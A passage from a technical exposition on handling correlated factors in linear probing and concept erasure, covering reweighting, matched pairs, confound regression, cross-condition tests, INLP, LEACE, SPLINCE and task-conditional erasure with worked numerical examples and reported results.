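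Reweighting keeps every example and counts those from rare cells more heavily. Training multiplies each example's error by a weight of 1/P(cell), where P(cell) is the share of the data in that example's cell. In the 80/20 data, the common cells hold 40% each and the rare ones 10% each, so the weights are 2.5 and 10, and an example from a rare cell counts four times as much as one from a common cell. Test accuracy needs to be either weighted the same way or averaged over cells.

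Neither method creates information about the rare cells. If each factor is present in half of 10,000 inputs, subsampling keeps a share 1 − β of them. Reweighting keeps them all, but uneven weights make averages noisier, and the effective number of examples (the number of equally weighted ones that would give the same precision) is a share 1 − β² of the total:

| β | Examples in each rare cell | Left after subsampling | Effective number after reweighting |
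|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 200 | 396 |

Reweighting is always at least as efficient by this measure, but in the bottom row each exception counts 99 times as much as a typical example, so a few mislabelled exceptions can determine the result. If a cell is empty, its weight would be 1/0 and neither method works. Each additional binary factor doubles the number of cells. With ten factors there are 1,024 cells, so 10,000 inputs would average fewer than ten per cell.

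Reweighting can also fail to change the direction a probe learns, which follows from the margin argument. When a probe can classify its whole training set correctly and trains for long enough, it ends up with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how much each one counts. In the four-point example, counting the two exceptions a hundred times does not change the best direction. Probes can often classify their whole training set correctly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a straight boundary separated the training images perfectly for all 148 objects, because the representation had far more dimensions than there were images. In such cases, reweighting has to be combined with a penalty on the probe's weights when they are large, or with stopping the training early. Reweighting always affects a difference of means, which is why White's replicated photographs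 gave him a better smile vector. Copying examples works like weighting them, but all copies of an example must stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe is tested on inputs it has already seen.

A direct check on any of these corrections is to predict the target from the correlate's label alone. If balancing has worked, this should do no better than chance. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared discarding examples, replicating examples and regression, and tested for each whether sex or recruitment site alone could predict binge drinking.

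### Matched pairs

A researcher who can make new inputs can build matched pairs instead of searching for exceptions to the correlation. The two inputs in a pair differ in A and agree in everything else, for example a sentence in the present tense and the same sentence in the past tense. If the contributions add, the two representations differ by exactly δ_A, and the average difference over many pairs estimates δ_A. The same pairs can train a probe, with B equally common in both classes. Unlike subsampling and reweighting, pairing also balances every other property that the two inputs share, including those that nobody has labelled.

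People can write such pairs by hand or generate them with rules. Kumar and colleagues recommended them as an alternative to methods that depend on an ordinary probe. They warned that the result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether the pairs cover every aspect of the concept. A probe trained only on pairs that change "is" to "was" may learn to recognise "was" and little else about tense.

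The edit can also introduce a new correlate. Adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning and makes it longer, so negation and length are perfectly correlated within these pairs. Adding a neutral word to the other sentence would remove the length difference. The pairs should also cover both values of B, because A may have a different effect when B is present.

Pairs found in existing data are limited by the same shortage of inputs in the rare cells as subsampling. Each pair needs one input with A and one without, at the same value of B. In 10,000 inputs with β at 0.6, the rare cells allow at most 2,000 such pairs, or 4,000 inputs, the same number that subsampling leaves. Found pairs also match only on the properties that someone recorded.

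### Regressing out the correlate

The remaining approach changes the representations instead of the selection of examples. For each coordinate of the representation, a linear regression predicts its value from B, and the researcher subtracts the prediction. When B is either present or absent, this amounts to subtracting the average of the inputs with B from each of them, and the average of the others from the rest. In the 80/20 example, with δ_A = (2, 0) and δ_B = (0, 3), those averages are (1.6, 3) and (0.4, 0):

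| Cell | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |
| A only | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
| B only | (0, 3) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Both | (2, 3) | (0.4, 0) |

The second coordinate, which held B, is now empty. But the average gap between inputs with and without A has shrunk from 2 to 1.28, which is 1 − β² times its original size, because the regression attributed part of A's effect to B. The score also still depends on B within each class. Among inputs with A, the average score is 1.6 for those without B and 0.4 for those with B.

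Fitting A and B in the same regression and subtracting only B's part avoids both problems when the contributions of A and B add. It leaves (2, 0) for inputs with A and (0, 0) for those without. This is the joint estimate discussed earlier, so it gets noisier as the rare cells shrink. Unlike a balanced probe, both versions need the value of B for every new input.

Brain-imaging researchers have used regression and balancing for years, because they often want to know what they can learn about a person from a scan beyond some obvious correlate. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that both methods can give misleading accuracies. They predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men's brains are about 15% larger on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether local differences in structure predict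 gender once brain size is controlled for.

Snoek and colleagues found that balancing their data made accuracy too high. They discarded people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated, but accuracy did not drop as they had expected. In simulations, they trained a classifier on the retained examples and tested it separately on the retained and discarded ones. The discarded examples were harder to classify, so removing them inflated the accuracy. Their illustration uses the simulated dataset with the largest effect out of 1,000, so the size of that effect is not typical. Brain size is also continuous, so it has no natural cells to balance. With two binary factors, each combination of values is a cell, and drawing examples at random within each cell keeps a representative sample of it, which leaves less room for this bias.

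Regression made the accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. Snoek and colleagues, like earlier studies, had fitted it to the whole dataset before dividing the data for cross-validation, in which each part in turn serves as the test set and the rest as the training set. This leaves correlations between the scans and the target that are smaller than chance alone would produce. When a correlation is almost exactly zero over the whole dataset, a slightly positive correlation in the training set must come with a negative one in the test set. The classifier learns the positive correlation and then does worse than guessing on the test set. The bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between target and correlate.

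Their fix is to fit the regression anew in each round on the training part only, and to subtract its predictions from both parts:

X_test, corrected = X_test − C_test W_train

Here X holds the representations, C the values of the correlate, and W the regression coefficients. The bias disappeared in both the simulations and the scans, and Snoek and colleagues concluded that, of the methods they tested, only this one controlled properly for the correlate. *Family lexicon*, which relates brain recordings to language models, used the same procedure to regress name length out of the recordings. The participants named people and places from their own lives, so the researchers could not balance the names for length.

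The same rule applies to probes of neural networks, where a representation may have thousands of dimensions and a probing dataset only a few hundred examples. Any step that uses the labels of the target or the correlate should use only the training data.

### Testing on combinations that the probe has not seen

A probe can pass a balanced test even if the network represents A differently depending on B. Suppose the four cell means are (0, 0, 0) for neither, (1, 0, 0) for A only, (0, 1, 0) for B only and (0, 0, 1) for both. A probe with weights (1, −1, 1) gives the two cells with A a score of 1 and the other two scores of 0 and −1, so it makes no errors. But the first coordinate signals A only when B is absent, and the third signals it only when B is present. The probe combines the two signals. In three or more dimensions, a linear boundary can usually split four points into any two groups.

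A stricter test is to train the probe on some cells and test it on others. For example, a smile probe is trained on photographs of women and tested on photographs of men, and then the other way round. Gender is constant during training, so it can't help, and the probe succeeds only if smiling looks similar in the representations of both groups. Neuroscientists call the probe's accuracy on this test cross-condition generalisation performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains how it differs from ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some trials from every condition, so the classifier has already seen all the conditions in training.

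In the three-dimensional example, a probe trained on the cells without B learns the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5. That coordinate is zero in both cells with B, so the probe classifies A as absent in both and is right half the time. The balanced test gave 100% accuracy.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, used this test to identify variables in what they call an abstract format, meaning that the code for the variable carries over to new conditions. They found that the two brain areas represented several variables in this format at once, and that simulated neural networks had similar representations. The recorded activity also had many dimensions, so a representation can have a common direction for each factor and still encode details specific to each combination.

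A probe can score at chance because its threshold is misplaced, even if its direction is useful. For example, let δ_A = (2, 0) and δ_B = (3, 3), the overlapping pair from the discussion of reading and changing. When the probe for A is trained on inputs without B, the class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the threshold falls at 1 on the first coordinate. When B is present, the means are (3, 3) and (5, 3), so both exceed the threshold and accuracy falls to 50%. The probe still ranks inputs with A above those without. Reporting how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, alongside accuracy, distinguishes a shifted threshold from a useless direction.

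Scores well below chance are also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a classifier trained to tell from brain activity whether a participant's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to the position of prey the participant had chosen to pursue, but 0.32 for prey the participant had not chosen. The second score means that the same axis encoded the position of unchosen prey with left and right reversed. A probe trained on all conditions together could have missed this reversal.

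The test is hard to run when cells are small, because each round trains on only some of the cells and needs enough examples in all of them for a reliable estimate. If one cell is empty, we can still run part of the test. For example, with no smiling men in the data, we can measure how often a smile probe trained on women wrongly detects a smile on a man, but not how often it detects a real one.

The choice of conditions to hold out from training matters as much as the amount of data. A probe for deception in a language model, trained on role-play prompts that produce lies and plain questions that produce honest answers, may learn to recognise role-play instead. Adding honest answers in role-play and lies in answer to plain questions allows researchers to train the probe on one format and test it on the other. But if the lies in both formats are also longer than the honest answers, a probe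 that detects only length would still pass the test.

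## What does projecting out one factor do to the factors correlated with it?

Removing a factor changes the representation itself, which also holds the factors correlated with it. The simplest method deletes a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1 along the direction chosen for A, the projection is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and subtracting that much of v from h leaves only the part of h at right angles to v. Bolukbasi and colleagues edited word vectors along directions like v in 2016 to reduce gender bias.

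The result depends on the direction v that is projected out. In the 80/20 data, A shifts the representation by (2, 0) and B shifts it by (0, 3), and the probe that separates A with the widest margin has the direction (1, 0). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves B's shift unchanged. B still predicts A with 80% accuracy, so making A unpredictable requires removing more than this one direction.

### Projecting repeatedly

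Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. INLP trains a linear probe for the factor, projects out the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. In the 80/20 data, the first round deletes the first coordinate. The second probe uses the second coordinate, because B predicts A, and the second round deletes that too. All four cells now lie at the same point, so INLP has removed B as well as A.

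Kumar and colleagues proved that INLP can do damage in its first round, because the probe may give weight to a correlated factor that it doesn't need. In the four-point example used earlier, one coordinate held the evidence for A, the other held B as +1 or −1, and the widest-margin probe for A weighted both equally. Projecting out that direction turns a point (x, y) into ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2). Suppose a second classifier detects B from the sign of the second coordinate, without using A. It correctly finds B in an input at (3, 1), but the projection changes that input's second coordinate to −1, so the classifier then reports that B is absent. An input with weaker evidence for A, at (0.5, 1), ends up with a second coordinate of 0.25 and is still classified correctly. The classifier's output for B now depends on the evidence for A, which the projection was meant to remove.

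Later rounds can't undo this mixing, according to the same theorem. Each round that finds a new direction also shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can delete everything.

To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to the representations of frozen "clean" classifiers, like the one in their negation experiment. Using the unwanted concept would not have helped these classifiers, so removing it should have changed nothing. On the artificial sentences, where the concept was length, accuracy at detecting number words eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation, and sooner at higher levels. On the contradiction task, where the concept was negation, accuracy fell to chance at every level except zero correlation. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

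A common safeguard is to stop INLP when task accuracy starts to drop. In the artificial sentences with 80% matching labels, accuracy started to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP, so stopping there would have produced a classifier that relied more on length, the concept being removed.

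These results also undermine amnesic probing, in which researchers conclude that a model uses a concept if removing the concept lowers the model's accuracy. By that test, all of these classifiers would appear to use concepts that they ignore. Because the classifiers were frozen, a drop in accuracy might mean either that INLP deleted the task information or that it moved the information to where the classifier could no longer read it.

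### Erasing in one step with LEACE

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) replaces the repeated probes with an exact condition for linear guardedness, the state in which no linear predictor of a factor can achieve a lower convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, than a constant guess. Linear guardedness holds if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the factor.

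For the first half of the proof, suppose the class means are equal. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so this average is the same for every class. A convex loss at the average of several predictions is never larger than the average of their losses, so the predictor can do no better than one that gives this average prediction to every input. For the other half, suppose a constant prediction minimises the cross-entropy. Then the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights must be zero at that point, which forces the class means to be equal.

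For a factor with two values, let c be the difference between the class means. A linear map achieves guardedness exactly when it sends c to zero, so a single projection is enough. The orthogonal projection along c does this, and researchers call it mean projection. LEACE also sends c to zero, but of all the maps that do so, it changes the representations least in mean squared distance. Its formula is

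r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Reading from the right, LEACE subtracts the mean from the input and multiplies by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. This step, called whitening, gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes correlations between coordinates. P then keeps only the component along the whitened c. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original input. If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the formula for a factor with two values simplifies to

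r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[x])] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

LEACE therefore moves each input along c by an amount proportional to a linear regression's estimate of A. An orthogonal projection also moves inputs along c, but by an amount that depends on how far they extend along c. Guardedness fixes only the direction to delete, so LEACE can move the inputs onto a different line or plane. This is why it can have an advantage even though the orthogonal projection always gives the nearest point on a given line or plane. A projection that isn't orthogonal is called oblique.

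In the 80/20 data, c is (2, 1.8). The first coordinate alone determines A, so LEACE subtracts half of c from every input with A and adds half of c to every input without it:

| | Original | Orthogonal projection along c | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (40%) | (0, 0) | (1.30, 1.17) | (1, 0.9) |
| A only (10%) | (2, 0) | (2.19, 0.17) | (1, −0.9) |
| B only (10%) | (0, 3) | (−0.19, 2.83) | (1, 3.9) |
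| Both (40%) | (2, 3) | (0.70, 1.83) | (1, 2.1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2.45 | 1.81 |
| Average with B minus average without B | (1.2, 3) | (−0.95, 1.06) | (0, 1.92) |

Both methods give inputs with and without A the same average, (1, 1.5), and both weaken B. Under LEACE, the gap for B in the second coordinate shrinks from 3 to 1.92, a factor of 1 − β², as it does when a regression removes a correlate. The vector c contains 0.6δ_B because inputs with A have B more often, so more data would not prevent this loss. LEACE avoids INLP's wasted rounds, but any method that achieves linear guardedness on correlated data has to delete the direction of c, unless it aims to hide A only among inputs with the same value of B.

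### What the guarantee leaves out

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover it. In the LEACE column of the table, a threshold of 1.5 on the second coordinate puts "both" above and "neither" below, and predicts A with 80% accuracy, as B did before. LEACE made the means equal by pushing the two exceptional cells outwards. A logistic probe would not find this threshold, because the large errors on the exceptions would cancel the gains on the typical inputs. The example is extreme because each cell is a single point, but it shows that a linear boundary can still predict a factor when a logistic probe fails.

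The guarantee also holds only for the distribution on which LEACE was computed. If we apply the map in the table to balanced data, the second coordinate averages 0.6 for inputs with A and 2.4 for those without. A linear probe can then detect A again, with the sign reversed. Non-linear classifiers may recover the factor even when the distribution hasn't changed.

The theorem also does not guarantee that any particular factor other than A is preserved. LEACE minimises the total change to the representation, but even a small change can remove most of a factor that accounts for little of the variance.

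### The geometric price

Projecting out one factor damages a second factor by an amount that depends on the angle between their directions. Let v be the direction to delete and u the direction to keep, both unit vectors, with cosine ρ between them. Orthogonal removal turns u into u − ρv, whose length is √(1 − ρ²).

An oblique map can keep u exactly, but Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that it must then amplify some other input. To see why, split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

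u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s

Here s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. A map P that deletes v and keeps u has Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Applying it to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²)Ps, so Ps has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). The map has to stretch s by at least this factor, and the following one stretches nothing by more:

P = u(u − ρv)ᵀ / (1 − ρ²)

| Cosine ρ | Angle | Length of u after orthogonal removal | Smallest amplification that keeps u | Effect on noise variance along s |
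|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | 1.15 | × 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 3.20 | × 10.3 |

At a cosine of 0.5, either choice does little damage. At 0.95, orthogonal removal leaves less than a third of u, while keeping u whole more than triples the noise along s. Samanta and colleagues also give a bound for compromises between the two. A map that deletes v completely and amplifies nothing by more than a factor of K must change u by at least 1 − K√(1 − ρ²). At a cosine of 0.95, that minimum is 0.69 with no amplification (K = 1) and 0.38 when K is 2.

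The oblique map keeps u at full length, but this doesn't make u easier to detect. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the cosine between u and v is 0.95. Orthogonal removal leaves a signal of 0.31 against noise of 1, and the oblique map gives a signal of 1 against noise of 3.20, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.31 in both cases. The oblique map restores the scale that later layers were trained on, but it can't restore information that lay along v.

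Removing A can weaken B when the two are associated in the data, even if the network represents them in orthogonal directions. In the 80/20 data, δ_A and δ_B are at right angles, so deleting δ_A would leave δ_B unchanged. But guardedness requires deleting c, which has a cosine of 0.67 with δ_B, so orthogonal removal shortens δ_B from 3 to 2.23.

### A test where no linear edit can work

If u and v lie on the same line, no linear map can delete one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues built this case in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature was present in 10% of the inputs, independently of the others. They fixed the directions for A and B to be exactly opposite, so ρ was −1, trained 30 such models, and compared several ways of removing B:

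| Edit | Detection of B from the output (0.5 is chance) | Squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both linear edits removed B and more than doubled the error for A. A model that always predicted that A was absent would have an error of about 0.041, so A was effectively lost. LEACE was slightly better than plain deletion, but its flexibility in where it moves the inputs couldn't help much here. The experiment covers only the limiting case, so it doesn't test the amplification bound at intermediate angles, such as those with cosines of 0.5 or 0.95.

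Retraining the output layer left A unharmed because the layer includes a non-linear step, which can block B's signal while passing A's. But B was still in the representation, because restoring a single number, the output layer's saved bias for B, brought detection of B back to 0.820.

The autoencoder can also learn opposite directions on its own. When Samanta and colleagues let it learn its directions, those for A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when the features were independent, and in 116 of 240 when A and B never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature slightly rarer, so the negative association may not explain the whole increase.

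### Preserving a chosen factor with SPLINCE

Researchers often know which factor they need to keep. Someone removing gender from a model that classifies biographies, for example, wants to keep profession. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add this requirement to LEACE. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in some copies of the paper), makes the smallest change that satisfies two constraints:

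PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here Σ_xz is the representation's covariance with the factor to remove, and Σ_xy is its covariance with the factor to keep. LEACE has only the first constraint. The second requires that the average difference between inputs with and without the kept factor stay unchanged. Both constraints can be met unless the two covariances share a direction. SPLINCE and LEACE are identical if the covariances are at right angles after whitening.

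In the 80/20 data, SPLINCE removes A and keeps the average difference for B at (1.2, 3). It does this by exaggerating B in the rare inputs that have only one of the two factors. Inputs with only B move from (0, 3) to (2.5, 5.25), and those with only A move from (2, 0) to (−0.5, −2.25). These inputs account for most of the mean squared change, which is 2.83, compared with 1.81 for LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues made this effect visible in CelebA photographs. They chose 10,000 images in which smiling and glasses usually went together, then used SPLINCE to remove smiling from the raw pixels while preserving glasses. In the two groups that broke this pattern, SPLINCE darkened the glasses of people who wore them without smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of people who smiled without glasses.

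### When preserving the covariance helps

Using SPLINCE instead of LEACE often makes no difference to a classifier trained afterwards. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear model retrained on the output without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. Both methods delete the same direction, so an invertible linear map converts one output into the other, and the retrained weights can compensate for that map. In the 80/20 data, orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all keep one quantity, the second coordinate minus 0.9 times the first. They differ only in the direction along which they place it and how much they scale it.

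The choice matters when the later layers stay frozen, because their weights were fitted to information in particular places in the representation. It also matters when retraining includes regularisation, because using a weak signal takes large weights, which the penalty discourages.

The researchers tested the second case on biographies, using a BERT language model they had trained to recognise professors. They varied how often being a professor matched being male in the training data, and tested on data without the correlation. At 90% matching, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, orthogonal projection kept 0.1%, and SPLINCE kept all of it by design. As the correlation grew, so did SPLINCE's advantage in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing combination of profession and gender. A similar test with toxic comments in three languages showed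 the same pattern. With very weak regularisation, the differences on the biographies disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

On the full set of biographies, which covers 28 professions less strongly tied to gender, SPLINCE had little to add:

| Method | Accuracy, frozen classifier | Accuracy, retrained classifier | Gender gap, frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| Orthogonal removal | 78.4% | 81.5% | 13.3 |
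| LEACE | 81.1% | 81.6% | 12.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 81.6% | 12.4 |

The gender gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier correctly recognises men's and women's professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap by about two points at most. Linear guardedness for gender across the whole dataset therefore did not make the classifier equally accurate for men and women within each profession.

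The clearest benefit appeared in frozen language models. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured whether "he" or "she" was more likely to come next. Each profession had a score for stereotype (high for "plumber") and one for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They removed the stereotype score from the last layer and set SPLINCE to preserve the factual score. Each entry below gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", with the stereotype score first and the factual score second. A value of 1 means no effect.

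| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.7 | 3.84 / 20.2 | 3.98 / 19.0 |
| Orthogonal removal | 0.80 / 5.9 | 0.84 / 4.8 | 0.87 / 3.5 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.1 | 0.88 / 16.3 | 0.88 / 7.7 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 / 24.3 | 0.81 / 33.2 | 0.82 / 13.4 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype effect. Orthogonal removal also removed much of the factual effect, LEACE removed less of it, and SPLINCE kept the most. But preserving a covariance in the representation, as SPLINCE does, evidently does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour, since the factual effect grew by more than half in both Llama 2 models. Editing the last nine layers of the smaller model raised the effect to 78, five times its original size.

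SPLINCE was less reliable on WinoBias, a test of whether a model can work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to. It improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models when applied to the last layer. In Llama 2 7B, its performance declined as the researchers applied it to more layers. They suggest this may be because SPLINCE has to preserve a separate covariance for each of the task's 40 professions.

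### Removing only what is strongly shared

The number of directions to delete also grows with the complexity of the unwanted factor. A factor with k values needs at most k − 1, but some researchers want to remove a whole vector of information. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what a medical model learns beyond the features experts already use, such as a map of the blood vessels in an X-ray image. Removing everything correlated with the expert features can delete nearly the whole representation, because most of it is at least slightly correlated with them.

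In the simplest example from Tello Ayala and colleagues, a representation holds four independent factors. The expert features contain an exact copy of the first, a noisy copy of the second with a correlation of 0.7, and noisy copies of the other two with correlations of 0.3. LEACE deletes all four factors. Their method instead whitens the representation and the expert features, finds the directions that correlate most strongly between them, and deletes only those whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two factors and keeps the last two intact.

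This method deliberately gives up linear guardedness, since it leaves correlations below the threshold in place. One version used artificial images and trained networks, with a correlation of 0.95 for the second factor. After removal, linear probes explained only 5% of the second factor's variance, compared with 71% and 64% for the two weakly shared factors. A quadratic probe still explained 82%, so the method had mainly made the second factor harder to read linearly.

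## What should removal aim at when the factor and the task are associated?

LEACE and SPLINCE hide a factor across the whole dataset. When the factor is associated with the task that the representation has to serve, this may be the wrong target. Suppose a hospital shares representations of its chest radiographs instead of the images, so that other hospitals can train detectors for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air from around the lung and which therefore reveals earlier treatment. Let W be the task label, collapsed lung, and let Z be the factor to hide, chest tube. (In the LEACE formula, W stood for the whitening matrix.)

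The representation can reveal the tube, Z, in two ways. First, patients with a tube usually have a collapsed lung, so anyone who learns the diagnosis, W, can make a good guess about the tube. No edit can prevent this if the diagnosis stays fully readable. Second, among patients with the same diagnosis, the representation may also distinguish those with a tube from those without, for example because the tube is visible in the image. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call the first imputation and the second conditional leakage. They argue that recipients are entitled to W and whatever follows from it, so an eraser should target only the conditional leakage.

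### Measuring conditional leakage

Their measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The best AUROC for Z that W alone can give is ½ + |β|/2, where β is the share of images with a collapsed lung among those with a tube, minus the share among those without. When images are scored by W, an image with a tube ranks above one without if only the first shows a collapsed lung, ranks below it if only the second does, and ties with it otherwise. The probability of ranking above minus that of ranking below is β, so the AUROC is ½ + β/2. If β is negative, reversing the score gives ½ + |β|/2. He and colleagues call this maximum the imputation ceiling, and prove that no score computed from a representation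 can exceed it if the representation contains no information about Z beyond what W gives.

A score above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but a score below it doesn't rule it out, because an attacker may do badly when comparing patients with different diagnoses and still do well when comparing patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional AUROC directly measures performance on same-diagnosis comparisons. It is the average of the AUROCs for Z within each value of W, weighted by the number of positive-negative pairs at that value.

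### Why one representation cannot meet both targets

The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance between a representation h and Z into a part within the task labels and a part between them. Let q be the share of inputs with W=1 and p the share with Z=1. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations for W=1 and W=0, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of h with Z within each of those groups. Then

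Cov(h, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + p(1 − p)β(m₁ − m₀)

The last term is the part that passes through the task. It arises because inputs with Z have a different mix of task labels from inputs without Z.

Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires the left side to be zero, and linear guardedness within each task label requires c₀ and c₁ to be zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero, so m₁ = m₀ whenever β isn't zero. W is linearly guarded exactly when its class means are equal. So when the factors are associated, a representation can't be guarded overall, guarded within each label, and still carry a linear task signal. SPLINCE preserves the difference m₁ − m₀ by design, so it must leave some covariance with Z within at least one label.

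The 80/20 example shows the conflict in numbers. Let A be the factor to hide, Z, and let B be the task label, W. The covariance within each label is (0.32, 0), and the part that passes through the task is 0.15 × (1.2, 3) = (0.18, 0.45). LEACE removes their sum, (0.5, 0.45). A map that removes only the part within the labels gives a different result:

| | Original | LEACE | Removal within labels |
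|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (40%) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.9) | (0.4, 0) |
| Z only (10%) | (2, 0) | (1, −0.9) | (0.4, 0) |
| W only (10%) | (0, 3) | (1, 3.9) | (1.6, 3) |
| Both (40%) | (2, 3) | (1, 2.1) | (1.6, 3) |
| Gap for Z, all inputs | (2, 1.8) | (0, 0) | (0.72, 1.8) |
| Gap for Z, same W | (2, 0) | (0, −1.8) | (0, 0) |
| Gap for W, all inputs | (1.2, 3) | (0, 1.92) | (1.2, 3) |

After LEACE, anyone who knows W can predict Z without error from the second coordinate, because among inputs with the same W, those with Z are always 1.8 lower on it. An audit that ignores W would miss this, since over all inputs the second coordinate gives an AUROC of only 0.64 for Z, well under the ceiling of 0.8. Removal within labels moves every input to the average for its value of W, which keeps all of the task signal and leaves Z predictable only to the extent that W predicts it.

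The same conflict arises for non-linear erasers that make the representation fully independent of Z. Suppose a score computed from such a representation depends on Z only through W. Let f₁ and f₀ be the probabilities that the score exceeds a given threshold when W is 1 and when W is 0. The overall probability of exceeding the threshold then differs by β(f₁ − f₀) between inputs with and without Z. Independence requires this difference to be zero at every threshold, so f₁ = f₀ and the score carries no information about W.

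Full independence does not always prevent conditional leakage, even when β is zero. Let W and Z be independent coin flips, and let the edited representation be E′ = W XOR Z, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Someone who sees only E′ learns nothing about Z, since both values remain equally likely, but can work out Z exactly if they also know W.

Fairness research had already found this conflict in predictions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) compares demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group membership, with separation, which requires them to be independent of group membership among people with the same true label. For a binary label, both can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are independent of the label. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that the conflict disappears if separation has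 to hold for only one of the two labels. The covariance equation also allows this, because c₀ can be zero as long as c₁ isn't.

Demographic parity also limits accuracy. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), if a representation is independent of the group, any predictor that uses it must have an error rate in at least one group of at least half the difference between the groups' base rates. That difference is β, so with a β of 0.77 the error rate would be at least 38.5% for patients with a tube or for those without.

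### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues turned removal within labels into a variant of LEACE. Their formula has the same form as the original, with Σ^−½ as the whitening step:

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P_C Σ^−½ (x − E[x])

P_C projects onto the span of the whitened c₀ and c₁, so the map removes two directions, or one if c₀ and c₁ are parallel, whereas LEACE removes one. Among all affine maps that set both covariances to zero, this map changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

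The map keeps the last term of the covariance equation, p(1 − p)β(m₁ − m₀). The overall covariance with Z is therefore proportional to the task signal, as it would be in a representation that revealed Z only through W. The task signal can still shrink if the task direction partly overlaps with c₀ or c₁ after whitening. Like LEACE, the method equalises only averages, so a non-linear attacker may still be able to predict Z among examples with the same label. Funke and colleagues' conditional penalty aims for full independence within each label, which is a stronger condition, but it requires training the encoder.

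Fitting the map requires both labels for every example, because c₀ and c₁ come from separate groups. Once fitted, the map deletes both directions from every input, whatever its diagnosis, so the hospital can process new images without knowing W or Z.

### A test on chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested the method on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand in which experts had marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so β is about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. The researchers fitted the erasers on some patients, trained the attackers on others, and tested on a third group. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the main results use whichever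 did better on validation data:

| AUROC | Raw | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional on diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
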